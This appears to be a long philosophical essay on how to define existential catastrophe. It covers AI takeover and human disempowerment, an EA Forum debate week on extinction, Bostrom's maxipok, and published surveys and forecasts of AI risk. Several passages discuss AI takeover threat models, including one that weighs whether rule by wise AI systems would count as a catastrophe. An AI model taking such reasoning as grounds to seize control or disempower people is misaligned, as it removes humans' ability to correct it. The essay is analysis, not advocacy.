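One good reason to count permanent disempowerment as a failure to Survive, as MacAskill does in his main text, is that we may be wrong about what is valuable. Bostrom argues that because we are so unsure of our ultimate aims, preserving and improving our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it is very valuable. People without power can't act on what they learn. If the AI systems got something badly wrong in the first century, humans might fully understand the mistake and still be unable to correct it for a billion years.

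Human comfort after a takeover would also be insecure, because it would depend on the rulers' goodwill. Rulers who keep everyone well fed may later change their goals, and humans would have no way to resist.

Self-government may also matter in itself. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the effort to build a more just society. Humans living comfortably after a takeover could still paint and study mathematics, but they couldn't decide what kind of society to have. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

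However, most of these reasons concern what AI rulers would *probably* do. If they were wise and kind, and filled the universe with good lives, it would be strange to put the result in the same category as a dead planet. Bostrom's argument about steering doesn't require humans to be in charge, because his "humanity" includes intelligent machines. AI systems that understood value better than we do, and acted on that understanding, might be the capable successors he hopes for.

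Another fair objection is that hardly anyone today noticeably influences the course of the world, and few people regard their lives as catastrophes for that reason. Kulveit and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that their argument is about losing collective power. Workers and voters have a great deal of power together, even though each has little alone.

On the expected-value definition, whether the takeover is a catastrophe depends on how likely the AI systems are to build a good civilisation. Suppose they have some chance of building one worth 50% of the best feasible future and otherwise achieve almost nothing, while the comfortable humans add negligible value. With the cut-offs used for the dictatorships, an expected value of 4% or 0.8%, the takeover is a catastrophe under Greaves's test if the chance of a good AI civilisation is less than 8% (with α at 50%) or less than 1.6%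 (with α at 90%). If that chance is 5%, the takeover is a catastrophe under the first threshold but not the second.

Greaves also explains why a definition might mention disempowerment directly. A definition can replace talk of value with a plain description of the cases we believe to be bad. This focuses attention, but it builds our beliefs into the definition, so people with other beliefs will think it picks out the wrong cases. "Permanent disempowerment" is such a description. It suits people who are confident that AI rulers would waste the future, but not people who think these rulers might use it well. The term also leaves open whether people would live or die, as does a single survey item about "extinction or severe disempowerment", such as the one in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026).

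### A vote on "our" extinction

The symposium was part of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, which ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users placed their avatars on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement "On the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of our ...".

Three footnotes changed what this meant. "On the margin" referred to where the next talented person or funder without a preference would do the most good. "Our" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life, so the sentence was about total extinction. The third footnote limited the second half to ways of improving the future other than preventing extinction. Toby Tremlett, who organised the week, explained in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* that broader existential risks, such as rule by an immortal dictator, belonged on the side of improving the future. After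 readers complained that "extinction" was hazy, he added that it would not count as extinction either if conscious AI systems with good lives had killed all humans.

MacAskill warned on the first day that the word "extinction" would confuse people. He thought total extinction was the clearest concept to vote on, but under that definition most work on AI safety counted as "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Someone who thought the most important task in the world was to stop a superintelligence from killing every human being would have to vote against giving priority to preventing extinction. He expected few people who properly understood the statement being voted on to agree with it.

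He suggested that people say which of four activities they considered most important:

1. *A future at all*: making sure that some intelligent life from Earth has a future.
2. *Better human futures*: improving the futures that humans control.
3. *Better AI futures*: improving the futures that AI controls.
4. *More human futures*: making it more likely that humans, not AI, are in control.

Preventing an AI takeover mainly aims at more human futures, preventing a human dictatorship aims at better human futures, and preventing a pandemic that might end intelligent life on Earth aims at having a future at all. The fourth and least familiar aim is better AI futures. It would include trying to make the world that misaligned AI produces somewhat better, even if the AI kills us all. MacAskill said in the symposium that public interest in such work is tiny and that he didn't expect society ever to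 put large resources into it.

### How voters read the sentence

The Forum's round-up, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, displayed the final vote as an image. Whatever the result, it wouldn't show what people in general think, because the voters were users of one website who chose to take part and could read one another's comments. But the comments show that voters answered different questions.

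In the week's *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), William Kiely wrote that the footnote about "our" completely changed the meaning of the sentence, because it implied that an AI takeover that killed all biological humans wouldn't be extinction as long as the AI survived. He therefore ignored the footnote and voted that he agreed fairly strongly. Owen Cotton-Barratt followed the footnote and *disagreed*, because he thought that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention and that nearly all of that risk concerned the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if every human dies.

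Another user, Robi Rahman, asked Cotton-Barratt whether he had read the scale backwards. Tremlett explained that Cotton-Barratt hadn't. Cotton-Barratt then said that some AI catastrophes would kill all humans without counting as extinction in this vote, and that he expected people to count them as extinction anyway. He hadn't settled the point before voting because it made little difference to his overall position.

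Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the sentence because existential risk is much broader than extinction, but would have leaned towards agreeing if it had said "existential" and "thrive" instead of "extinction" and "survive". Tejas Subramaniam stayed close to the middle, mainly because he thought much of the existential risk from AI came from scenarios where it disempowers humanity without killing everyone. He therefore saw alignment work (giving AI the goals its makers intend) as at least partly a way to improve futures in which we survive.

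Tremlett moved the boundary as he explained it during the week. In the symposium he said that a world with no humans and many *unconscious* AI systems was one of the key extinction scenarios, although such systems might well be intelligent. The next day he considered rewriting the footnote to say so. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagree about what has moral value would then disagree about what extinction is. He also asked whether an extinction would become a survival if one small part of an otherwise worthless AI system had a little value. The same difficulty affects Greaves's narrow definition and any other that makes survival depend on sentience.

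A commenter under the announcement had already ranked the main outcomes from best to worst: human control, even under a dictator; the end of humanity; the destruction of all life on Earth; and a misaligned AI takeover. The commenter put takeover last because aliens might otherwise settle much of the space the AI would take, and they might share more of our values than the AI would. On this ranking, an outcome that counted as survival in the vote could be worse than one that counted as extinction. The commenter also guessed that a takeover had only about a one-in-three chance of killing nearly all humans within a century, and said their answer to the question depended on how takeovers that did not do so were counted.

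### How likely is total extinction?

The estimated risk also depends on the definition. The user finm put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%. They struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left only ruins and no surviving AI, and thought asteroids and similar disasters were unlikely too. They added that most work on existential risk wasn't really aimed at preventing extinction in this sense.

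MacAskill answered that the important question was whether we would pass a *point of no return* this century. For example, an extinction event might kill humans and most other mammals, with no species capable of technology evolving again before all life on Earth died out within a billion years. He tentatively put the chance of this at between 1% and 5%. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suggested that the most likely cause might be an engineered pandemic. Such a pandemic wouldn't kill off most other species, so the outcome depends largely on whether one of them would eventually develop a technological culture. Mogensen thought it reasonably plausible that none would. Bostrom had noted in 2013 that another species is less likely to replace us if the great apes die out too.

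Colbourn put the risk of extinction this century at about 90% unless the world enforced a moratorium on superintelligence. His figure is far higher than finm's estimate of less than 1%, partly because he thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely, and partly because he doesn't think the AI systems left afterwards would be alive in the relevant sense or matter morally. The two figures are therefore estimates of different events, and a person could accept both by believing that AI will probably kill all humans and will almost certainly survive.

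### Was the vote about existential risk at all?

On 20 March Maxime Riché objected that both sides of the vote were work on existential risk. He was replying to a user called Hawk.Yang, who thought that improving the future was broad enough to include foreign aid and better government, while existential risk was a small specialism. Riché answered that improving futures in which we survive *is* a way to reduce existential risk, and that AI governance and technical alignment were among the most effective ways to do it. He saw the vote as a choice between "extinction risks" and "alignment risks".

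On Bostrom's definition, Riché is right about most of the examples people had in mind, since a future of empty machines is an existential catastrophe even though it isn't total extinction. But the second half of the sentence covered more than he acknowledged, including raising the value of the future from, say, 60% to 70% of the best feasible value, which doesn't prevent an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. The wording also allowed Hawk.Yang's foreign aid, if it improved the future by some means other than preventing extinction.

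A user called jackva criticised the week, arguing that few projects predictably fall on one side of the line. An exchange in the symposium gave this some support. When Lizka asked what anyone would do differently depending on the answer, OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples, because a more careful transition to superintelligence would help with both goals. He did suggest that someone focused on total extinction would have more reason to work on asteroids, supervolcanoes and methods for controlling AI systems, while someone focused on the value of the future would have more reason to work on whether digital minds are conscious and what rights they should have.

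## A pleasant future that falls far short of the best

Suppose that nobody seizes power, AI stays under human control, and people live well for a billion years, but humanity achieves only about 5% of what it feasibly could have. This future may well count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even though the people in it would have little to complain about and most would be surprised to hear it called one.

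Bostrom uses the term *unconsummated realisation* for a flawed realisation in which humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. Examples include worlds whose inhabitants are less happy than they could have been, though possibly much happier than we are, and worlds whose inhabitants are very happy but missing some other crucial ingredient.

MacAskill treats the same kind of shortfall as a failure of Flourishing. He writes that people asked to picture utopia might describe a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things we now want. He thinks moving from today's world to this *common-sense utopia* might be a very small improvement compared with moving from there to the best feasible future. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes it in more detail. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are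 wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Common-sense utopia might not meet one condition in Bostrom's definition, that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw. Its people are free and keep learning, so they might discover what they were missing and change course. Bostrom wouldn't mind a delay. He thinks a civilisation would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use, and he calls a delay of several million years "brief". Common-sense utopia would be a flawed realisation only if something stopped it from improving, such as an unbreakable early treaty against settling other star systems.

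### How could such a good future be worth so little?

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the value of a future using gambles: a future is worth 5% of the best feasible one if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of near-term extinction. Many people would refuse to trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for that gamble. If they are right to refuse, common-sense utopia is worth more than 5%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious when value is measured this way. They also describe an opposing view, "easygoing liberalism", on which material abundance and the freedom to live as one likes are basically enough for a future at least half as good as the best feasible one.

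Their case against easygoing liberalism is that a society could get one important thing wrong without noticing. The clearest example is the size of a civilisation. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to our solar system, but people already alive may gain nothing from a larger civilisation, so they may never want one. The gap is even wider on Bostrom's figures. If common-sense utopia lasted a billion years and each person lived for a century, it would contain 10^18 lives, while he thinks a mature civilisation could support 10^52 or more.

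Other possible mistakes concern who lives in the future and what their lives are like. People might own digital minds as they now own software, and leave them much worse off than they could have been. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and soon be outvoted, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. The future might contain blissful minds with no friendships, knowledge or freedom. If only conscious experience matters, though, a society that preferred friendship and knowledge to bliss might waste its resources.

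Several of these mistakes are opposites, so no society could make all of them. But whatever a society chose, it would have thrown away most of the value it could have achieved, according to some moral view. Common-sense utopia could still be worth a lot, but its inhabitants would need to answer several hard moral questions correctly, and they couldn't tell from their happiness and wealth whether they had.

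Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors. Suppose there are five factors, and a future scores 100% on four of them and 5% on the other. Its average score is 81%, but the product is only 5%. A future that scored 55% on all five would also be worth about 5%. If this is the right way to combine the factors, a future can do well in most respects and still lose nearly all of its possible value.

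Multiplication is easy to justify for some factors. The total happiness in a population is the number of people times their average happiness, so the total is small if either is low. It's harder to justify for goods such as beauty and freedom, since a free society with ugly buildings still seems to have most of the value of its freedom. How bad a single flaw would be therefore depends on how much the value of each good depends on the others, and people with different moral views will disagree about that.

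History gives the argument some support. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often the wrong wasn't obvious even to its victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that our treatment of tens of billions of farmed animals a year is a similar failure. These examples are good evidence that societies overlook serious wrongs, but weaker evidence that one overlooked wrong could eliminate 95% of the future's value.

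If value simply adds up across lives, common-sense utopia falls below MacAskill and Trammell's 0.1% threshold for near-zero value. Anything that locked it in this century would then count as a failure to Survive, though MacAskill uses this future as an example of surviving *without* flourishing. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out a related problem, that measuring futures as fractions of the best feasible one can make those near zero sound barren. Their joy and discovery would still be real, and could dwarf everything good that has happened so far.

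### A catastrophe compared with what?

Whether getting stuck in a pleasant future would be a catastrophe depends on what we compare it with. Bostrom compares it with the best that humanity could have achieved, so merely missing a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord show why this is awkward by imagining a planet where life might have arisen but never did. It seems clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it underwent an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years.

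They think Earth has probably had at least one eucatastrophe, when life began. The rise of intelligence may have been another, if it wasn't inevitable. Greaves defines a eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the entire existing expected value of humanity's future. She adds the industrial revolution as a plausible example, and suggests that successful space settlement or "friendly" advanced AI might be future ones.

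The comparison is then with how good we currently expect the future to be, and Greaves uses a simple model to show what follows. It has one very good outcome, a much worse one, and extinction, which is much worse again. She gives no numbers, but some invented ones make the model easier to follow. Let a great future be worth 1, a pleasant one 0.05 and extinction 0, and suppose for now that humanity will certainly get either the great future or the pleasant one. If the great future has a probability of 0.5, the expected value is

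0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525

An event that made the pleasant future certain would reduce this to 0.05, a loss of about 90%. The loss is just large enough to exceed the higher of Greaves's two thresholds, so the event is an existential catastrophe. If the great future has a probability of only 0.01, the expected value is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

The same event now reduces the expected value by only 16%, so it isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold. An event that made the great future certain would multiply the expected value by almost 17, and would clearly be a eucatastrophe.

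| Probability of the great future | Expected value now | Loss if the pleasant future becomes certain | Gain if the great future becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.905 | 94% | 0.1 times the current value |
| 50% | 0.525 | 90% | 0.9 times the current value |
| 10% | 0.145 | 66% | 5.9 times the current value |
| 1% | 0.0595 | 16% | 15.8 times the current value |

So the less likely someone thinks a great future is, the less its loss counts as a catastrophe. An optimist and a pessimist could agree on how good both futures would be, but disagree about whether settling for the pleasant one would be an existential catastrophe. Their disagreement wouldn't affect the value of improving the odds, because raising the probability of the great future by one percentage point adds 0.0095 to the expected value whether it starts at 1% or at 90%.

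MacAskill, one of the pessimists, expects a future in which we survive to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If he is right, getting stuck in a pleasant future that is 5% as good as the best would reduce expected value by less than half, so it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe even at Greaves's lower threshold. People who think we'll probably fail to flourish therefore have less reason than optimists to call that failure an existential catastrophe.

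A risk of extinction can even turn the loss into a gain. Suppose the great future has a 1% chance, the pleasant one 79% and extinction 20%. An event that guaranteed the pleasant future would raise the expected value slightly, from 0.0495 to 0.05, because it would also remove the risk of extinction.

Few possible futures are great, but that alone doesn't justify putting a tiny probability into this model. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. The probability of a great future likewise depends on whether anyone will aim for one and whether they'll know what to aim for.

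The baseline also moves over time. Suppose reformers raise the chance of a great future from 1% to 50%, and governments then sign a permanent treaty that guarantees a merely pleasant one. The treaty counts as an existential catastrophe, though it wouldn't have without the reformers' work. This makes sense as a measure of what the treaty destroys, but it would be strange to conclude that the reformers made the world more dangerous.

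Greaves also discusses whether failing to reach a great future is an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally an event, but never founding one isn't, so she says we could call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. A treaty that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe, because signing it is an event. By this standard, a society that never got round to leaving the solar system might lose just as much without a catastrophe.

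### The genie's offer

Bostrom's idea of flawed realisation rests on value judgements, and classifying a pleasant future also requires one of them. Some of these judgements are easy. He expects general agreement that it would be a dismal failure if a small population lived in misery in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers went to waste. Common-sense utopia is much harder to judge.

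Bostrom proposes treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. An unexplored cave is unsafe if, for all we know, a hungry lion lives there. Now suppose an event would reduce biodiversity without affecting any being that matters morally. We may not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but if we are sure that losing it wouldn't be *good*, we have a reason to prevent the loss. By the same reasoning, a future can pose an existential risk even when we know exactly what will happen in it, because we don't know how bad it would be.

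He illustrates this with a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he says, we would still face a serious existential risk, because we might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was in fact dismally flawed. Common-sense utopia is a good candidate for that mistake because it is close to what many people would ask for.

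Suppose someone is 70% confident in easygoing liberalism and 30% confident that size matters so much that common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing. Following Bostrom, they could say that wishing for a permanent common-sense utopia carries a 30% existential risk. They could never learn from later observation whether the catastrophe had happened. They could instead average the value of common-sense utopia across the two views. If it is worth 90% of the best feasible future on the first view and nothing on the second, the average is 63%, which hardly sounds like a catastrophe. But averaging requires measuring value on the same scale under both views, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that.

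### Does maxipok miss the difference?

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", does not distinguish between outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows it must decide whether a pleasant future counts as OK, and either answer can lead to a bad choice.

If a pleasant future counts as OK, a follower of maxipok would choose a guaranteed pleasant future over a 99% chance of a great one and a 1% chance of extinction. With the values used above, that means choosing an expected value of 0.05 over 0.99. If a pleasant future does not count as OK, they would choose a 50% chance of a great future and a 50% chance of extinction over a 49% chance of a great future and a 51% chance of a pleasant one, even though the expected values are 0.5 and 0.5155.

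These problems would largely disappear if all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. Bostrom wrote in a reply to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into "two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously.

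MacAskill and Assadi call the clustering assumption *Dichotomy*. In their precise version, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either near zero or very large, and nothing we do can move it between the two. They argue that Dichotomy is false and that following maxipok can therefore do harm.

In the main example, *Strong World Government*, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. A follower of maxipok would choose the world government.

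To show what goes wrong, MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if we do nothing useful, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if we take the action. The benefit is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

They call the first term the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. If the future without the world government is worth 100 provided we survive, the calculation is

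(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

Someone who looks only at existential risk counts the gain of 1 but not the loss of 5. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that following maxipok can lead to bad choices, but not how often it would.

### Do likely futures cluster?

MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for clustering. If any of them works, a lasting pleasant future worth 5% isn't realistic, because a pleasant future would either improve until it was nearly the best, be nearly the best already, or be worth almost nothing.

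Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving and in time approach "the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which might draw a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value towards 90%. But an immortal dictator needn't improve, since they could learn what was good and not care, or deliberately avoid moral arguments to keep their existing goals.

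Economics offers a better reason to expect improvement. People's selfish wants may be fairly easy to satisfy, while their wish to do good may have no such limit. If so, even people with only a slight wish to do good would spend most of their wealth on it once they became enormously rich. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no obvious limit either, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. People who spend their wealth on moral aims may also have the wrong aims, such as building ever more temples to their favourite god.

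A commenter on the EA Forum gave a further argument for convergence. If future people want to do whatever is *in fact* right and share their information, their moral beliefs should become more alike, and so should the futures they create. The commenter conceded that this wouldn't happen among people with fixed aims. If I want to help chickens and you want to help cows, no new fact will settle our disagreement. Even if the argument is correct, it only shows that these futures would be similar, and they might all be mediocre in the same way.

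The second argument for clustering is that value might have a low upper limit. A common-sense utopia might then be almost as good as any future could be, and nearly every decent future would belong in the top cluster. This fits the common-sense intuition, which MacAskill and Assadi say they share, that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

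They still reject the argument, partly because there is no obvious lower limit on how bad things can get. If a solar system full of beings in agony became ten times larger, it would plausibly be ten times worse. About 10^22 star systems are within reach. If one peaceful solar system is nearly as good as things can get, while suffering could fill all the others, even a tiny chance of that suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who held this view might think it best to promote extinction, which is the opposite of what Bostrom intended.

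The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If almost everything else produces less than a thousandth as much value, a civilisation that doesn't make valorium is close to worthless compared with one that does. Common-sense utopia would then belong in the bottom cluster, and a follower of maxipok would be right to treat it as a catastrophe.

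MacAskill and Assadi find only thin evidence on how intense the best experiences could be, and they remain agnostic. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount, which suggests that extremes are less extreme than we might think. None of this comes near to establishing a factor of a thousand, and human feelings may be a poor guide to what other minds could experience.

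Their more general objection applies even if valorium exists. Different groups may divide up space, and only some of them may make valorium. If the valorium-makers controlled 30% of the resources, the future would have roughly 30% of the possible value, and their share could just as easily be any other percentage.

The same commenter drew the opposite conclusion from dividing space among groups. If there were *very many* groups, their differences would average out, so most futures would have similar total value and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. This would make the average more predictable, but people might still be able to change it. If good values were more common when settlement began, the average across territories would be higher.

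MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who gives some credence to a clustered future and some to an evenly spread one should give some to outcomes in the middle. They note that if the best futures are much better on the theory that supports clustering, that theory could dominate the calculation despite being unlikely. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to theories with ever larger stakes, until the expected value was no longer finite.

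One could also defend maxipok by accepting that futures could fall anywhere on the scale but denying that we can do much about where ours falls. On this view, the effects of everything short of extinction, including dictatorships, wars and changes in values, will eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support preventing extinction, but not preventing existential catastrophe in general. It would give no reason to work on AI alignment, for instance, since an AI takeover wouldn't end the civilisation that humans began. They also think a lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems could copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals, and a group that held a star system might be able to defend it indefinitely against a much richer attacker.

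The commenter doubted that even AI systems would stay the same forever. New evidence might change what their concepts meant, and so their goals. Any randomness in their behaviour would also give a locked-in world some chance of escape. If so, a pleasant future might not stay at 5%. But a permanent tyranny would also be less likely, so this is a reason to doubt most of the existential catastrophes in which people survive.

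### Is a rule of thumb ever false?

MacAskill and Assadi posted a shorter version of their argument, *Against Maxipok*, on the EA Forum in January 2026. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt objected to their calling maxipok "false". He argued that Bostrom had offered it as a rule of thumb, so we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. Cotton-Barratt has himself argued against the stronger claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good should follow maxipok. But he thought MacAskill and Assadi had made Dichotomy easy to refute by choosing an unusually strong version of it.

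He found a weaker version more plausible. Perhaps *most* lock-ins that would take us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, so a follower of maxipok would already try to prevent them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

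Whether his version covers a pleasant future worth 5% of the best feasible one again depends on the baseline. Compared with the best feasible future, 5% is below his 10% line. But if we would otherwise expect a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, the pleasant future is half as good as that, which is well above his line. His version also doesn't cover Strong World Government, which loses only 5% of the future's value. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about whether real choices would more often involve small losses like this or nearly total ones.

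Cotton-Barratt also had a practical objection. Before giving up maxipok, he would want guidelines for finding better actions, not just proof that they exist. MacAskill and Assadi suggest working on "grand challenges" instead, meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. But they don't show that people who tried to follow this advice would do better than those who followed maxipok. Following it requires estimating the value of very different futures, which is the hardest thing in the subject to estimate.

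Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to lock in. This advantage is smaller under Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe than if the term meant only extinction, because those governments would also disagree about which futures are dismally flawed.

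In his discussion thread, Moorhouse described both maxipok and aiming for a great future as rough ways to find the action with the highest expected value. A reader named Rafael asked why we shouldn't look instead for a very good future that is easier to reach and hard to lose. Moorhouse answered that he didn't think anyone should simply maximise the chance of a great future, since that might mean giving one person enormous power and hoping for the best. He hoped that both approaches would lead to similar actions in practice, and noted that concentrated power looks bad for both. He added that the plan with the highest expected value isn't always the right thing to do.

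Rafael replied that the nearest good future may sometimes lie in the opposite direction from the best one, a problem that the philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. For example, in the two-outcome model, a gamble with a 10% chance of the great future and a 90% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.1, twice that of a guaranteed pleasant future. A follower of maxipok would take the gamble if a pleasant future counts as an existential catastrophe, but not otherwise.

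## Published estimates of existential risk

The best-known published estimates of existential risk range from 1% to about one in six. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about the dangers, but the estimates also cover different events. Someone who counts a pleasant but mediocre future as an existential catastrophe will give a higher estimate than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about what is likely to happen.

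In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. This is his own judgement, not a survey result. The figure includes disasters that humanity would survive, so the total alone doesn't show how likely extinction is.

### Forecasts of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute used much narrower outcomes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made and discussed forecasts in four stages. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 89 of them were experts and 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

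The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the results of a forecasting tournament on risks up to 2100. The tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%.

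These thresholds make outcomes easy to classify, but they don't match any of the philosophical definitions. If 4,000 survivors of a pandemic repopulated the Earth, the tournament would still count the pandemic as extinction, although humanity had recovered. Parfit's nuclear war that kills 99% of people would count only as a catastrophe, because about 80 million people would be left. By the experts' figures, roughly 70% of catastrophes would not cause extinction. The forecasts don't cover whether the survivors would rebuild, so we can't tell how many of these would be existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense.

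Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone who registers, also has an estimate of the probability of human extinction, which MacAskill quoted as about 4% in August 2025. The estimate changes over time because users choose which questions to answer and can revise their forecasts whenever they like.

Both sets of forecasts cover *human* extinction, so they include an AI takeover that kills everyone, even if the machines go on to build a civilisation, but not a takeover that leaves billions of people alive.

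Even the phrase "existential catastrophe" can have a narrow meaning. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse had to begin before 2100 and keep either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A rich and populous world dictatorship would therefore not count, however long it lasted.

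### What AI researchers were asked

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, surveyed AI researchers about yet another outcome in October 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of the people contacted took part.

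Each respondent saw only one of the three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a question about how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: future AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
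| Loss of control: human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100 years: future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Overall effect: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median probability was twice as high when the question asked about a disaster caused by people's inability to control advanced AI as when it asked about one caused by advances in AI generally. It should have been no higher, because any disaster caused by loss of control is also caused by advances in AI. The 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents, had produced the same two medians.

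Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the means, which is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a difference that sampling alone would produce). A plausible explanation is that naming a way for the disaster to happen makes it easier to imagine. The difference doesn't show that researchers hold the illogical view that loss of control is more dangerous than AI as a whole.

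The medians also exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. In the loss-of-control group, 51.4% answered 10% or more. If 2% of the group had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps most researchers expect any such disaster to happen within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

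None of the wordings separates extinction from disempowerment. One researcher might answer 10% because they expect AI to kill everyone if it takes over, and another because they expect it to keep people alive without any power. Grace and colleagues note that answers to the question about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to answers to the other questions, and suggest that most respondents who gave such outcomes some probability were thinking of extinction or equally severe disempowerment. That may be right, but it doesn't show how the probability divides between extinction and disempowerment.

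People also may not have stable probabilities for events like these. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the AI Impacts questions. AI researchers might be less affected by framing because they are used to working with numbers, but the loss-of-control result shows that it still affects them.

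### The newest figures

The leader of AI Impacts' survey of researchers says in the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods that she ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

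For the general wording, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median had doubled since 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points, so the typical researcher may not have become twice as worried. Across the three wordings about extinction or disempowerment, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled.

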